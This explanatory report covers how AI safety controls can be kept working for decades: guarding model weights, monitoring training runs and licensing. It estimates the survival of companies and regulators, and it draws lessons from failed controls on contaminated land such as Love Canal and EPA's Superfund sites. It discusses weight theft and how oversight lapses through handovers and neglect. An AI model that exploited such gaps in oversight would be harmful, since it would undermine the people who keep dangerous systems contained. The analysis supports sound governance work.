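# Keeping AI safety controls working for decades after the institutions that created them change

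## Which AI safety controls would have to last, and what can change around them

An AI safety control is a continuing duty meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as guarding a dangerous model or reporting to a regulator before training a new one. Much safety work finishes once a developer has tested a model and published the results, but a stored model has to be guarded indefinitely because it doesn't become less capable with age. Some current proposals would require people to carry out duties like this for decades, and the organizations responsible would be young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Over 50 years, companies merge or fail, agencies close and reopen under other names, and the staff who understood the original danger retire. Writing a control that survives these changes involves legal, financial and administrative problems, which the people who look after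 nuclear waste and polluted land have worked on for much longer than anyone in AI.

### Containment, monitoring and licensing

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) refers to hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable chips without asking the developer.

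Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to set a model's weights. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations at half their peak speed, and about four years to perform 10²⁴. Large training runs therefore need thousands of expensive chips, which makes them visible enough to regulate.

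A containment duty obliges a company to keep a model or its weights confined, or to destroy them and prove it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains one. Under its security commitment, which the website *AI Act Documents* reproduces, developers agree to protect their riskiest models against theft and unauthorised release over the whole life of the model. The commitment ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies have a good reason to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the EU's AI Act.

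A monitoring duty is a duty to report AI training or use and to let outsiders check the report. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligence, have drafted a treaty between the United States and China that centres on such a duty. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it to an international technical body. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the report would include the code, the data and the expected compute, and the body could ask for the model at intermediate stages and pause the run if something alarmed it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

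A licensing duty is a duty to obtain and keep official permission to train or release certain models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Congress around the start of December 2026, would create one for releases, but it is not law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which no advanced model is released without approval. The three kinds of duty also overlap in practice. MIRI's draft treaty requires inspectors to approve monitored runs, so a developer under it would also have a licensing duty.

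### Decades, or a short transition

One reason to expect that safety controls will be needed for decades is that a model is a file, which can easily be copied before the disk holding it fails. A faithful copy of a model made in 2026 will be the same model in 2076, probably running on faster chips. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a House bill that its sponsor has since revised, already lists storing a model, along with developing, using and deploying one, among the activities that can contribute to a catastrophe.

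The other reason comes from proposals to stop frontier training for a long time. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, "potentially decades". One condition they suggest for lifting it is a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they recommend preparing for a long halt, because nobody knows how hard the problem is and leaders who have prepared for one can always shorten it. This is a decent argument for being able to keep a control going for decades, but a weaker argument that decades will be needed. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further. His bill, which Barrett (2026) reported in September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI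 'superintelligence'*, would ban superintelligence permanently.

Others think the dangerous period will be short. In one version of this view, AI systems will do most of the alignment research themselves during a brief pause. Scher and colleagues reject this as a gamble, since the first systems able to do the research may not be trustworthy or do it well enough. In another version, a new model can find weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them, so its developer holds it back until the repairs are done, after which it is much less dangerous.

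Anthropic did roughly this in April 2026 with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as saying that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the aim was to patch vulnerabilities before models of that strength reached the public. Two months later Anthropic put a model called Fable 5 on general sale, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same. OpenAI had earlier withheld its GPT-2 model, in February 2019, because it feared convincing fake news, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI published the full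 weights that November.

The Mythos case is poor evidence that containment duties will be short. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had never formally planned a general release of that version. More importantly, only a restriction on access ended after two months. Fable 5 reached customers as a service whose safeguards pass risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without those safeguards, so Anthropic still has a reason to guard the weights. GPT-2 is better evidence because OpenAI released its weights, but it was far weaker than the models at issue now.

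### Institutional constancy

Nuclear materials raised the same difficulty earlier. In a 1996 paper, Todd La Porte and Ann Keller of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what an organisation would need to keep promises that benefit people not yet born. They used the term "institutional constancy" for an institution's faithful performance of old commitments across generations of staff. La Porte then applied the idea at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, where he observed the plutonium facility on and off for about a year. He reported his findings in *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (1998). Bruce Matthews, who ran the division La Porte studied, wrote in the preface that the mission to manage plutonium "will outlive us all".

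Constancy matters because trial and error, the way most organisations learn, does not work here. It works when harm appears soon enough for the same people to notice, care and correct their mistake. If the harm appears two generations later, the people who made the mistake have gone and the damage may be past repair. Until then, staff get no useful signal, because a year in which the guards did nothing can look exactly like a year in which they did their job.

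La Porte and Keller therefore asked what would keep an organisation faithful to its original agreement without such feedback. Some of their conditions concern the organisation's will. It needs a formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the agreement, leaders of high standing who publicly commit to that goal, and working norms that staff pass on to their successors. It also needs pressure from regulators and from public groups that keep watching. The other conditions concern its capacity. It needs the skills and administrative means to do the work, and rewards for doing it. It also needs money to pass knowledge from one generation of workers and managers to the next, analysts who study how present decisions affect the distant future, and the ability to spot early signs of failure and correct them.

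La Porte and Keller arrived at these requirements by reasoning and had few long-lived cases to test them on. La Porte wrote in 1998 that there were "only the slimmest of analytical bases" for designing such institutions wisely. They also fit a public agency or a national laboratory, which continues to exist as its staff turn over, better than they fit an AI company, which may not survive.

### What a control has to survive

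Every control depends on several bodies, or keepers: the company or other body that must carry it out (the duty-holder), the regulator, the funder and the office that holds the records. Any of them can fail. The duty-holder can go bankrupt, sell the business or merge into a firm whose managers have never heard of the duty. Funding for the control can also run out while the company survives, because guarding a model that earns nothing only costs money and is easy to cut in a bad year.

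Loss of institutional memory is harder to notice. Engineers leave, taking with them the knowledge of where the backup copies are, and their successors inherit a locked server with no explanation of why it is locked. Existing rules on AI records cover much shorter periods. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU Code calls for companies to keep documentation on each model for at least ten years.

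A legislature can abolish the regulator or leave it understaffed, or a new government can lose interest in it. The philosophers Düvel and Schmidt (2026) define long-term problems as those whose harm mostly arrives after about 20 years or more. They observe that later policymakers can easily thwart what earlier ones began, and treat this as built into democracy, where lawmakers answer to present voters. International law would not remove the difficulty. MIRI's draft treaty is intended to hold for as long as the danger lasts, but it would let a state withdraw on 12 months' notice.

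A control can also become outdated as the technology changes, even if everyone responsible for maintaining it stays in place. A rule that applies above 10²⁴ FLOP stops catching dangerous models once developers can build them with less compute. MIRI's draft tries to address this by letting its technical body revise the thresholds, with a review conference every three years, but that only works while competent people remain to revise them. One loss leads to another in this way. Without money, inspections stop, and then nobody finds out that the records are gone.

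### How far the comparison with contaminated land holds

The longest practical experience of such problems comes from land that was too expensive to clean completely. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) cites the department's estimate that 109 of its 144 waste sites were unlikely to become fit for unrestricted use. At such sites, officials rely on institutional controls, which are legal or administrative limits on the use of land or water that remains contaminated, such as a covenant that forbids digging wells. Fences, warning signs and guards reinforce these limits.

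AI containment resembles the long-term care of contaminated sites in the ways that matter for designing institutions. The hazard remains after the profitable activity has stopped. Protection costs money every year, brings in none, and depends on people who had no part in the original decision. The surroundings also change, as Denver's growth towards the old Rocky Flats weapons plant showed the Council's committee. The committee told planners to assume that many barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail, as a warning in the deed did at Love Canal in New York State, where a school and houses were built around a buried chemical dump. The same assumption seems right for AI controls.

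Weights are harder to track than land, though. Land stays where it is and has a title record, so a buyer who checks the deed can learn of a restriction that the seller forgot to mention. A person can copy weights to another country and leave the original untouched, and no public register lists who holds them. The closest equivalent is in the EU Code, which, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, requires companies to keep a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations where they store the weights of unreleased models. That registry could disappear along with the company, and it cannot list a copy that a thief has made. Inspectors can sample polluted groundwater, which moves slowly, but after a leak of weights there may be nothing to sample and no way to get them back.

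A containment duty can become irrelevant if others reproduce the ability it guards, which cannot happen with the waste under a weapons plant. On past trends, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. The EU Code allows for this by exempting a model once its capabilities are inferior to those of some model whose weights anyone can download. A containment duty may therefore lose its purpose well before its term ends, while monitoring and licensing become harder as more people are able to train dangerous models. Unlike contaminated land, a model can also be deleted. The Department of Energy estimated in 2000 that its sites would need another $151 billion to $195 billion of spending. Erasing a file costs almost nothing, though proving to a sceptical outsider that no other copy exists is expensive.

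### The example developer

An invented company, the example developer, faces all of these problems. It holds one model that it and its regulator judge too dangerous to release. It has three 50-year duties: to keep the model's weights confined, to report its large training runs and let outsiders check the reports, and to hold a licence before it begins any such run. The outside monitoring costs $20 million a year in today's money, or $1 billion over 50 years, before counting any return on money set aside in advance.

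For a large AI company in 2026 that cost is small, but it recurs for 50 years. An engineer who is 30 when the company locks the weights away will be 80 when the term ends, and the United States will have held 12 or 13 presidential elections in between. The company has to pay for the last inspection in the fiftieth year even if it no longer sells anything. If it has merged with another firm or gone bankrupt by then, somebody else has to know about the duty and be obliged to take it on.

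## Estimating how long a control is needed and how long its keepers survive

The example developer's 50 years is a round number. Whoever drafts a real control has to justify its length, then assess whether the organisations carrying it out are likely to exist for that long. Choosing the length depends mostly on judgement, but there are decades of data on how long organisations survive.

### Choosing the period

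The obvious choice is to keep a control for as long as the hazard lasts. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), which advised the US government on a planned nuclear waste repository, took this view. The Environmental Protection Agency's existing standard assessed repositories over 10,000 years, but the report found no scientific basis for that limit. Because the greatest exposures might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years later, it recommended judging the site at the time of peak risk, whenever that fell within the period of stable geology. Protection set this way doesn't end while the danger is still growing, but it requires knowing how the danger changes over time. Geologists know much more about this for a repository than AI researchers do for AI systems.

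The fall in compute needed to match a model offers a rough estimate of how long its weights need containment. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, developers could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with only 10²² FLOP after a little over six years, because 3^6.3 is about 1,000. A small company could afford that training, and a thief would gain little by stealing the old weights. By this estimate, a 50-year containment duty is far too long. The trend may slow, though, especially if governments halt frontier work, and it can't be used to set an end date for monitoring or licensing. A regulator probably shouldn't give all three duties the same term.

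Another approach is to keep the control until a better safeguard arrives, as MIRI proposes for its halt. This makes the control easier to defend, because the people burdened by it can see what they are waiting for. But the safeguard may arrive late. The United States had no permanent disposal site for its high-level nuclear waste in 1995 and still had none thirty years later, and the waste remained in temporary storage.

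Plans should also allow for a wait longer than the average. If researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding the safeguard, they will need 20 years on average. But a control funded for only 20 years would have a 36% chance of running out of money before they find it, and one funded for 50 years would still have an 8% chance.

Legislators often prefer a fixed term with a review at the end, which suits budgets and makes officials reconsider duties they might otherwise forget. The number of years is somewhat arbitrary, though, and the review may not happen. If it doesn't, a duty that lapses without renewal can end through neglect, while one that continues by default may burden a company for no reason. Guarding dangerous model weights longer than necessary does less harm than letting their protection lapse too early.

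These approaches work better together. The drafter can arrange money and successors for the long end of the estimate, and schedule reviews every few years so officials can end the control early if the hazard fades or a safeguard arrives. The example developer's 50 years is best understood as this kind of planning period.

### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) analysed 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database, and as dead when it stopped. They asked whether the hazard rate, the chance per year that a surviving company dies, rises or falls with age. Earlier researchers had argued both that it falls, because young firms lack experience, and that it rises, because old firms become rigid.

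The rate was roughly constant, apart from a slight dip in the first few years after listing. With a constant hazard rate λ, the fraction of companies remaining after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The half-life, the time by which half of them have gone, is 0.693 divided by λ.

The estimated half-life depends on how researchers treat companies that still existed when the data ended. If they count only companies that both appeared and disappeared within the period, the half-life is about 7 years. That is too short because the count leaves out the longest-lived companies. Daepp and colleagues also divided the number of exits by the total years all the companies had existed, including the survivors. This gave a hazard rate of 0.058 a year and a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that don't assume a constant hazard rate gave half-lives between 10 and 11 years.

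These small differences grow over 50 years. At a rate of 0.058, 5.5% of companies survive that long. Another fitted curve, which allows for a group of very long-lived firms, gives about 10%, while the 7-year half-life gives less than 1%. Companies that were larger when they entered the database tended to last longer, so a large AI developer may do better than the average. Even so, relying on any particular company for 50 years would be unwise.

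Few of these exits were business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15.2% of the companies left the stock market listings, and the database labels the reason for 28% of exits only as "other". When one company buys another, its offices, staff and computers often carry on under new management. A change of owner is therefore a much more common danger to a containment duty than bankruptcy.

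### How long regulators last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 US federal agencies he studied, or 59%, had been terminated by the end of 1997. All had been created since 1946. Political scientists had long assumed that government agencies were almost never terminated. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government had abolished it outright or had changed its name, location and functions together. A simple renaming or transfer didn't count.

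The remaining 41% overstates the chance that an agency lasts 50 years, because it includes agencies that were only a year or two old in 1997. Dividing the 251 terminations by the 6,550 agency-years in the data gives a hazard rate of about 0.038 a year. If that rate were constant, about 15% of agencies would last 50 years.

That figure is probably too low, because an agency's risk changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the agencies that Congress or the president had set up as temporary, and found that the hazard rate starts low, peaks at about five years and then mostly declines. They argue that politicians first wait to see how an agency performs, because closing it is costly and hard to reverse. An agency that survives this period has usually satisfied them or avoided a conspicuous failure.

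*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives the most useful estimate, using a model in which an agency's risk of termination can rise and then fall. With other characteristics held equal, a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving 50 years, and other agencies had about a 25% chance. Lewis could observe agencies for at most 52 years, and few of them were old, so the 50-year figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve he chose.

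Older agencies seem to have survived better. Lewis cites an earlier study by Herbert Kaufman, who followed agencies that existed in 1923 and found that only about 15% had disappeared half a century later. Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, and those agencies had already survived their early years, which a new AI regulator would not have done.

International bodies have a mixed record too. States founded 561 intergovernmental organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them closed within 20 years of founding. As with Lewis's 41%, the 61% that still existed isn't a 50-year survival rate. Technical and scientific organisations survived better than most, and when they closed, states often replaced them with something similar. That is mildly encouraging for the technical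 body in MIRI's draft treaty. However, security organisations did worse, and a body that polices a halt between two rival powers would resemble both types.

### The chance that the control lasts

Suppose the example developer's containment duty needs both the company and the regulator, because the company holds the weights and only the regulator can check on the company. Engineers call this a series arrangement. If each one's survival is independent of the other's, the chance that both last is the product of their separate chances. With 5.5% for the company and 48% for the regulator, that is 0.055 × 0.48, or about 2.6%.

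In a parallel arrangement, either body can do the whole job. For example, the regulator might have the power, money and equipment to take over the weights if the company disappears. The control then fails only if both bodies do, so its chance of lasting is 1 − (0.945 × 0.52), or 51%. The table keeps the company's chance of lasting at 5.5% and varies the regulator's.

| Basis for the regulator's chance of lasting 50 years | Regulator lasts | Both last | At least one lasts |
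|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate from Lewis's 2002 data | 15% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Non-regulatory agencies in Lewis's 2004 model | 25% | 1.4% | 29% |
| Raw share of agencies still alive in 1997 | 41% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Regulatory agencies in Lewis's 2004 model | 48% | 2.6% | 51% |
| Kaufman's established agencies | 85% | 4.7% | 86% |

The raw 41% gives results fairly close to those of the better model, but only by luck. When the control needs both bodies, the company is so likely to disappear that the control will probably fail even if the regulator is very durable. When either body is enough, the regulator provides nearly all the protection.

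In theory, backups raise the odds further. If four independent bodies each had a 48% chance of lasting, and any one of them could do the whole job, there would be a 93% chance that at least one remained. A control that relies on a company, a regulator, a funder and a record office, with no substitute for any of them, needs all four to last. On the same assumptions, the chance of that is about 5%.

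### Counting handovers instead

These sums are too pessimistic because a duty can outlast the company that holds it. If somebody takes over the duty every time a company disappears, no single company has to last 50 years. If each new duty-holder faces the same hazard rate of 0.058 per year, the duty will need 2.9 handovers on average over 50 years. If each handover succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none has failed by year 50 is e^(−2.9(1 − q)).

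If no handover succeeds, the duty's chance of surviving is the original 5.5%. The chance rises to 23% if half of them succeed, and to 75% if 90% succeed. For a 90% chance of survival, more than 96% of handovers must succeed.

The same formula can account for the causes of company deaths. If the duty passed to the new owner in every merger or acquisition but was lost in every other kind of exit, it would have about a 20% chance of lasting. If only bankruptcy and liquidation ended the duty, the chance would be about 79%. Which figure is closer depends largely on how the law treats a company's duties when the company changes hands, but also on the exits that the database calls "other", which nobody can classify from the published figures.

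The drafter has much more influence over handovers than over how long a company lasts. A regulator can require an AI developer to name a successor, and can refuse to approve a sale until the buyer accepts the duty, but it can't make the developer survive until 2076.

### Shared shocks and nominal survival

The sums are right only if keepers fail independently, but some events threaten many of them at once. In Lewis's 2002 study, the hazard rate for agencies was about two and a half times higher in wartime than in peacetime. It was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, and it more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. An election could therefore remove both an AI regulator and the agency meant to replace it.

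Shared shocks don't change the result much for the company and the regulator. Even if the regulator survived whenever the company did, the chance that both lasted would be only 5.5%, the same as the company's own chance, and the chance that at least one lasted would fall only from 51% to 48%. Shared shocks matter much more for two similar regulators. If each has a 48% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 73% if their fates are independent, but only 48% if they always fail together. A backup is therefore more useful if it answers to a different government or gets its money from a source that the same election can't affect.

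An organisation can also survive without doing its job. Carpenter and Lewis note that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead while it still exists in law, and they mention the Interstate Commerce Commission as an arguable case. They consider this rare, and such cuts often come shortly before formal closure. They also found that the government closed fewer agencies when its deficit was high, which makes sense if closing one costs money at first. A regulator may therefore survive a decade of tight budgets but have too few inspectors to make site visits. If a surviving regulator has an 80% chance of still doing its work, the 48% chance that it survives becomes a 38% chance that it survives and does the work.

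An agency's work also often outlives the agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis's figures therefore overstate how often the government abandons a task. They are still useful for controls, because in every transfer the new staff may lose a file or drop a small programme that nobody remembers.

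AI may change all of these rates. Company survival has differed between periods before. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a 2022 paper, compares groups of more than 500,000 start-ups founded from 1994 onwards with companies from 1947 to 1954, and the earlier companies disappeared faster. If AI made markets turn over twice as quickly, the hazard rate would double to 0.116 and 0.3% of companies would remain after 50 years. If AI instead helped established companies hold their position and halved the original rate, 23% would remain. AI could also let a small office keep watch over many duties cheaply. Nobody has data on these effects, which is a good reason to avoid designs that only work at one particular rate.

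### What the Yucca Mountain committee could not predict

The National Research Council's Yucca Mountain committee had to deal with much longer periods. It thought scientists could assess most of the repository's physical and geological behaviour over about a million years, but it concluded that projecting the behaviour of human society over very long periods is beyond the limits of scientific analysis. For example, nobody could estimate how often people in the distant future would drill into the waste.

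The records of companies and agencies cover about fifty years, so a planner can put rough odds on whether one will survive that long. Estimates beyond a century or so would extend the survival curves well past anything that Lewis or Daepp and colleagues observed, and such estimates can be badly wrong. Using a hazard rate of about 0.1 a year, Daepp and colleagues calculate that no company in the world should reach the age of 200, yet several have lasted for hundreds of years.

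For the drilling problem, the committee recommended that planners assume an intrusion happens and calculate the resulting harm, without considering how probable the intrusion is. This approach is also useful over decades. The example developer's regulator could assume that the company disappears in year ten, then work out who could enter the building where the weights are, who would hold the encryption keys, and who would pay the $20 million for outside monitoring in year eleven.

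## How controls on contaminated land have failed

The case of a duty-holder that vanishes in year ten has real parallels on polluted land in the United States. For decades, companies and agencies have cleaned up only part of the waste at some sites, restricted what later owners could do with the land, and moved on. Some of these restrictions failed within a few years, and there have been enough failures to show how a long-term duty breaks down.

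### Why cleanups leave waste behind

The Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up badly contaminated sites and charge the polluters. Many of these cleanups stop before the land is fit for every use. In *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes?*, Applegate and Dycus (1998) attribute this at nuclear weapons sites to cost, the limits of treatment technology, the risks of digging up and transporting waste, and the political difficulty of moving it between states. Some of the materials are also practically indestructible. Mercury never breaks down, and strontium-90, which has a half-life of 29 years, stays dangerous for nearly 300 years by the usual rule of ten half-lives.

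The law permits this because EPA judges a cleanup mainly by the risk to people, and that risk depends on exposure. If nobody digs in the soil or drinks the water, the calculated risk can be acceptably low even though the contamination remains. A site may therefore be clean enough for a warehouse but not for a nursery, and officials rely on an institutional control to stop anyone from building one there.

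Relying on these controls makes a site's safety depend on people who had nothing to do with the cleanup. *Use of Institutional Controls as Part of a Superfund Remedy* (Pendergrass, 1996) describes a study of 77 Superfund sites in which about 90% of the risk, as the researchers weighted it, fell on future populations who might use the land or groundwater differently.

### Love Canal

The best-known failure began with an unfinished canal in Niagara Falls, New York. William Love proposed it in 1892 for shipping and hydropower, but work stopped after about half a mile. The Hooker Chemical Company started dumping waste there in 1942 and finished buying the land by 1947. According to the National Research Council, Hooker acknowledges leaving 20,000 to 25,000 tons of chemical waste in the canal and knew that many of the compounds were toxic.

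In 1953 Hooker covered the full canal with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. By most accounts, the deed, which was in the public land records, contained a warning about the hazard and a statement that Hooker would not be responsible if the waste injured anyone. The board promised not to build on the filled area.

The promise failed first, and by 1955 an elementary school was open on top of the dump. The warning had no power to stop the building work, even though the board was the buyer named in the deed and not a later owner who might have missed it. Pendergrass likewise points out that the deed notices federal rules now require at closed hazardous waste facilities don't themselves restrict anything. At most, they inform a buyer and give EPA a possible basis for claiming authority over that buyer.

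Meanwhile, developers built houses on the land next to the canal. Here the notice failed in a different way, because it didn't reach the people at risk. Homebuyers later reported that nobody had told them about the chemicals or the deed. Checking the title to their own plots may not have helped, since their houses stood beside the dump rather than on it. Local planning rules might have protected them, but English and Inerfeld's *Institutional Controls for Contaminated Sites* lists zoning among the controls that failed to hold back development.

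By the late 1950s, residents at Love Canal were complaining of sickness, smells, black sludge and chemical burns on their children. Complaints are a crude form of monitoring, but these were accurate. La Porte and Keller worried about harm that appears too late for an institution to learn from it. At Love Canal the signs appeared within about five years, but it was nearly two decades before government and health officials took the complaints seriously.

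Accounts of who was to blame differ. Hooker knew what it had buried, and it sold the land for a token price on terms that protected itself. The school board took the land with a warning attached and built a school on it. English and Inerfeld mainly blame weak zoning and private land-use restrictions, which makes the case a failure of the legal system more than of either party. Accounts also differ on who filled the canal. The city dumped rubbish there too, and residents say the US Army did the same, which the Army denies. Allan Mazur's 1998 book on the case is subtitled *The Rashomon Effect at Love Canal*, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a killing.

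Whichever side of this argument is right, the seller had given up the land, and the board that received the warning also wanted to build on it. Nobody with both the power and a reason to stop the school stepped in. The same problem could arise in AI if a developer sold a dangerous model with a letter describing the danger, and no regulator had to approve what the buyer did next.

### What federal auditors found in 2005

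Love Canal happened before the United States had a national system for such sites, so *Hazardous Waste Sites* (2005) is a better test of modern practice. This report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 268 sites in two EPA programmes. These were Superfund and a programme under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) that deals with contamination at facilities that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste.

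GAO could compare older cases with recent ones at the 144 sites where cleanup was finished. The other 124 had only reached the stage at which EPA chooses a remedy. GAO did not choose the sites at random and excluded those owned by federal agencies, so its figures can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. The table gives the results for the finished cleanups by US fiscal year.

| Finished cleanups | Sites examined | Sites with waste left in place | Of those, sites with at least one control |
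|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund, 1991–1993 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| RCRA, before 2001 (two regions) | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Superfund, 2001–2003 | 53 | 32 | 28 |
| RCRA, 2001–2003 | 31 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the four older Superfund sites with remaining waste had no control. Across the two programmes, 4 of 12 older sites had a control, compared with 32 of 36 recent ones. That is a large improvement, although there were too few older sites to tell much about how bad things were before.

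Having at least one control is an easy test to pass, though. EPA normally requires every planned control to be in place before it removes a site from the Superfund list, but only 24 of the 32 recent Superfund sites met that standard. At two others the controls came late, and at two the plans had never called for any. The most worrying are the remaining four, where managers believed that certain controls existed until GAO asked for the paperwork. EPA's project manager for institutional controls suggested that staff may have lost track of the task in the sometimes long gap between finishing the physical work and formally closing the site.

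This was an ordinary mistake in which someone had to file a document after the interesting work was finished and didn't. Nobody had repealed the control, and no company had gone bankrupt. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake after a tense decision not to release a model, once the engineers have moved on to the next one.

#### The planning documents

The auditors also read the documents in which EPA had recently chosen remedies, and 108 sets of them called for controls in at least some circumstances. EPA's guidance told staff to work out what the control should achieve, what legal or administrative form it would take, when it would start and end, and who would be responsible for it. Sixty-nine of the 108 sets did not show that staff had adequately considered all four.

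Staff described the purpose of a control far more often than they said who would look after it. Of the 93 Superfund sets, 86 gave the control's objective and 81 mentioned the form it would take, at least in general terms, but only 11 named anyone to monitor it and 13 anyone to enforce it. Twenty-four documents called for "deed restrictions" without saying what the deed would restrict, although EPA guidance warned against that phrase.

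EPA's project manager said, reasonably, that some documents may have been vague on purpose because officials had not yet decided who would carry out the remedy. The agency agreed that staff should consider all four points when choosing a remedy, but didn't agree that the answers belonged in the decision document. If staff leave the answers for later, somebody has to remember to return to them. Some managers of the sites GAO reviewed had not helped prepare the original documents, and GAO warned that they might not fully understand which controls the documents meant.

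#### The checks

Where waste remains at a Superfund site, the law requires a review at least every five years. At one site, a control banned any use of groundwater without EPA's written approval. The review in April 2003 found that someone had pumped more than 25 million gallons for drinking water in 2002 alone. The violation had lasted at least a year, and the official who did the review didn't know when it had started. At another site, GAO auditors found people digging. The EPA official in charge didn't know about the digging and had last visited four years earlier.

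Some reviews would not have caught a missing control even if they had been done on time. GAO asked officials about 36 Superfund sites with waste left in place, and at 8 of them the reviews had not verified that the controls existed. Managers of three of these sites said they generally didn't check. Managers of four others said they did, but the controls at those sites had never existed. The manager of the eighth wasn't sure whether a review included such a check.

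Other bodies were also monitoring 26 of the 32 recent Superfund sites, but fewer than half of these arrangements covered compliance with the controls, and none included a specific check that the controls were in place. Most of the monitors were checking something else, such as groundwater samples. One town official refused to monitor a site despite significant evidence of trespassing. This weakens the case for counting extra keepers in the previous section's survival calculations, because a second body adds protection only if it looks for the failure that the first one missed.

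EPA objected that the audit covered so few sites that it could exaggerate the problem, and that a missing control doesn't prove anyone has been harmed. Both objections are fair, and GAO neither made an estimate for sites in general nor measured illness. But when a control that EPA chose as an essential part of a remedy is missing, people get less protection than the agency thought they needed. EPA's own early tracking data suggest that gaps were fairly common. Of 154 sites that had been taken off the Superfund list with waste still in place, 48 had no controls in their decision documents. EPA warned that staff had entered the data quickly and that the data might be wrong.

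### A golf course and a housing development

Two smaller cases show why it matters when somebody notices that a control has failed. In the early 1990s the federal government sold land near its Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee for a golf course. The deed prohibited use of the groundwater, which contained an industrial solvent from one of the plants. Within a few years the Department of Energy discovered that, despite the prohibition, a well was being drilled to water the course. The department has since improved its oversight of deeds on the surrounding land.

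Oregon had told a county that nobody should use a closed landfill without state approval, but developers built houses on it anyway. State employees found the houses only after people had moved in, and tests showed contamination in the residents' wells. The state then blocked further building, but the residents were relying on bottled water when Pendergrass wrote. He says such cases were becoming more common in Oregon as housing spread into rural areas once used for dumping.

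The Oregon warning went to a county government that could have passed it on or enforced it but apparently did neither. Because the duty was split between two levels of government, each could easily assume the other was handling it. Pendergrass concludes that one authority should take the lead, with other controls in place in case it fails.

At Oak Ridge, a National Research Council committee found a building that workers had decontaminated only up to eight feet from the floor, on condition that nobody did anything above that height. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and the Council calls the example speculative, but it is hard to believe that people will observe an invisible line across a wall for several decades. An AI company might rely on a similar rule if it kept a dangerous model on a shared computer system and told staff never to open the folder that holds it.

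### Closer studies of eleven sites

The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, examined four Superfund sites in detail. Its researchers found it harder than expected to find suitable sites, because most of those they considered had little or no practical experience with institutional controls. The four they chose therefore had more of this experience than usual.

*Protecting Public Health at Superfund Sites* (Breggin, Pendergrass and van Berg, 1999) describes sites where officials had carried out only some of the controls they planned or promised. At Bridgewater, Massachusetts, officials recorded land-use restrictions with the deeds but never ran the public education programme that the plan required. Midvale, Utah, adopted rules for digging in residential gardens where some contaminated soil remained, but never kept its informal promise to teach residents about them.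 In two old mining areas, Cherokee County, Kansas, and Jasper County, Missouri, local health departments worked well with federal agencies on education and residents knew about the danger, but nobody had yet put the planned zoning and deed restrictions in place.

At every one of these sites, some controls existed and others didn't, so counting the sites with controls would not have revealed the missing ones. This split fits Breggin and colleagues' explanation that people tend to neglect tasks whose purpose isn't obvious and that nobody else seems to care about. They also note that EPA didn't have to consult local governments before choosing a control that those governments would have to run.

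Kevin Kostelnik of Vanderbilt University compared seven sites where waste was buried at shallow depth, including Love Canal, in *An Analysis of Institutional Responsibilities for the Long-term Management of Contaminant Isolation* (2005). For each type of control, he drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it.

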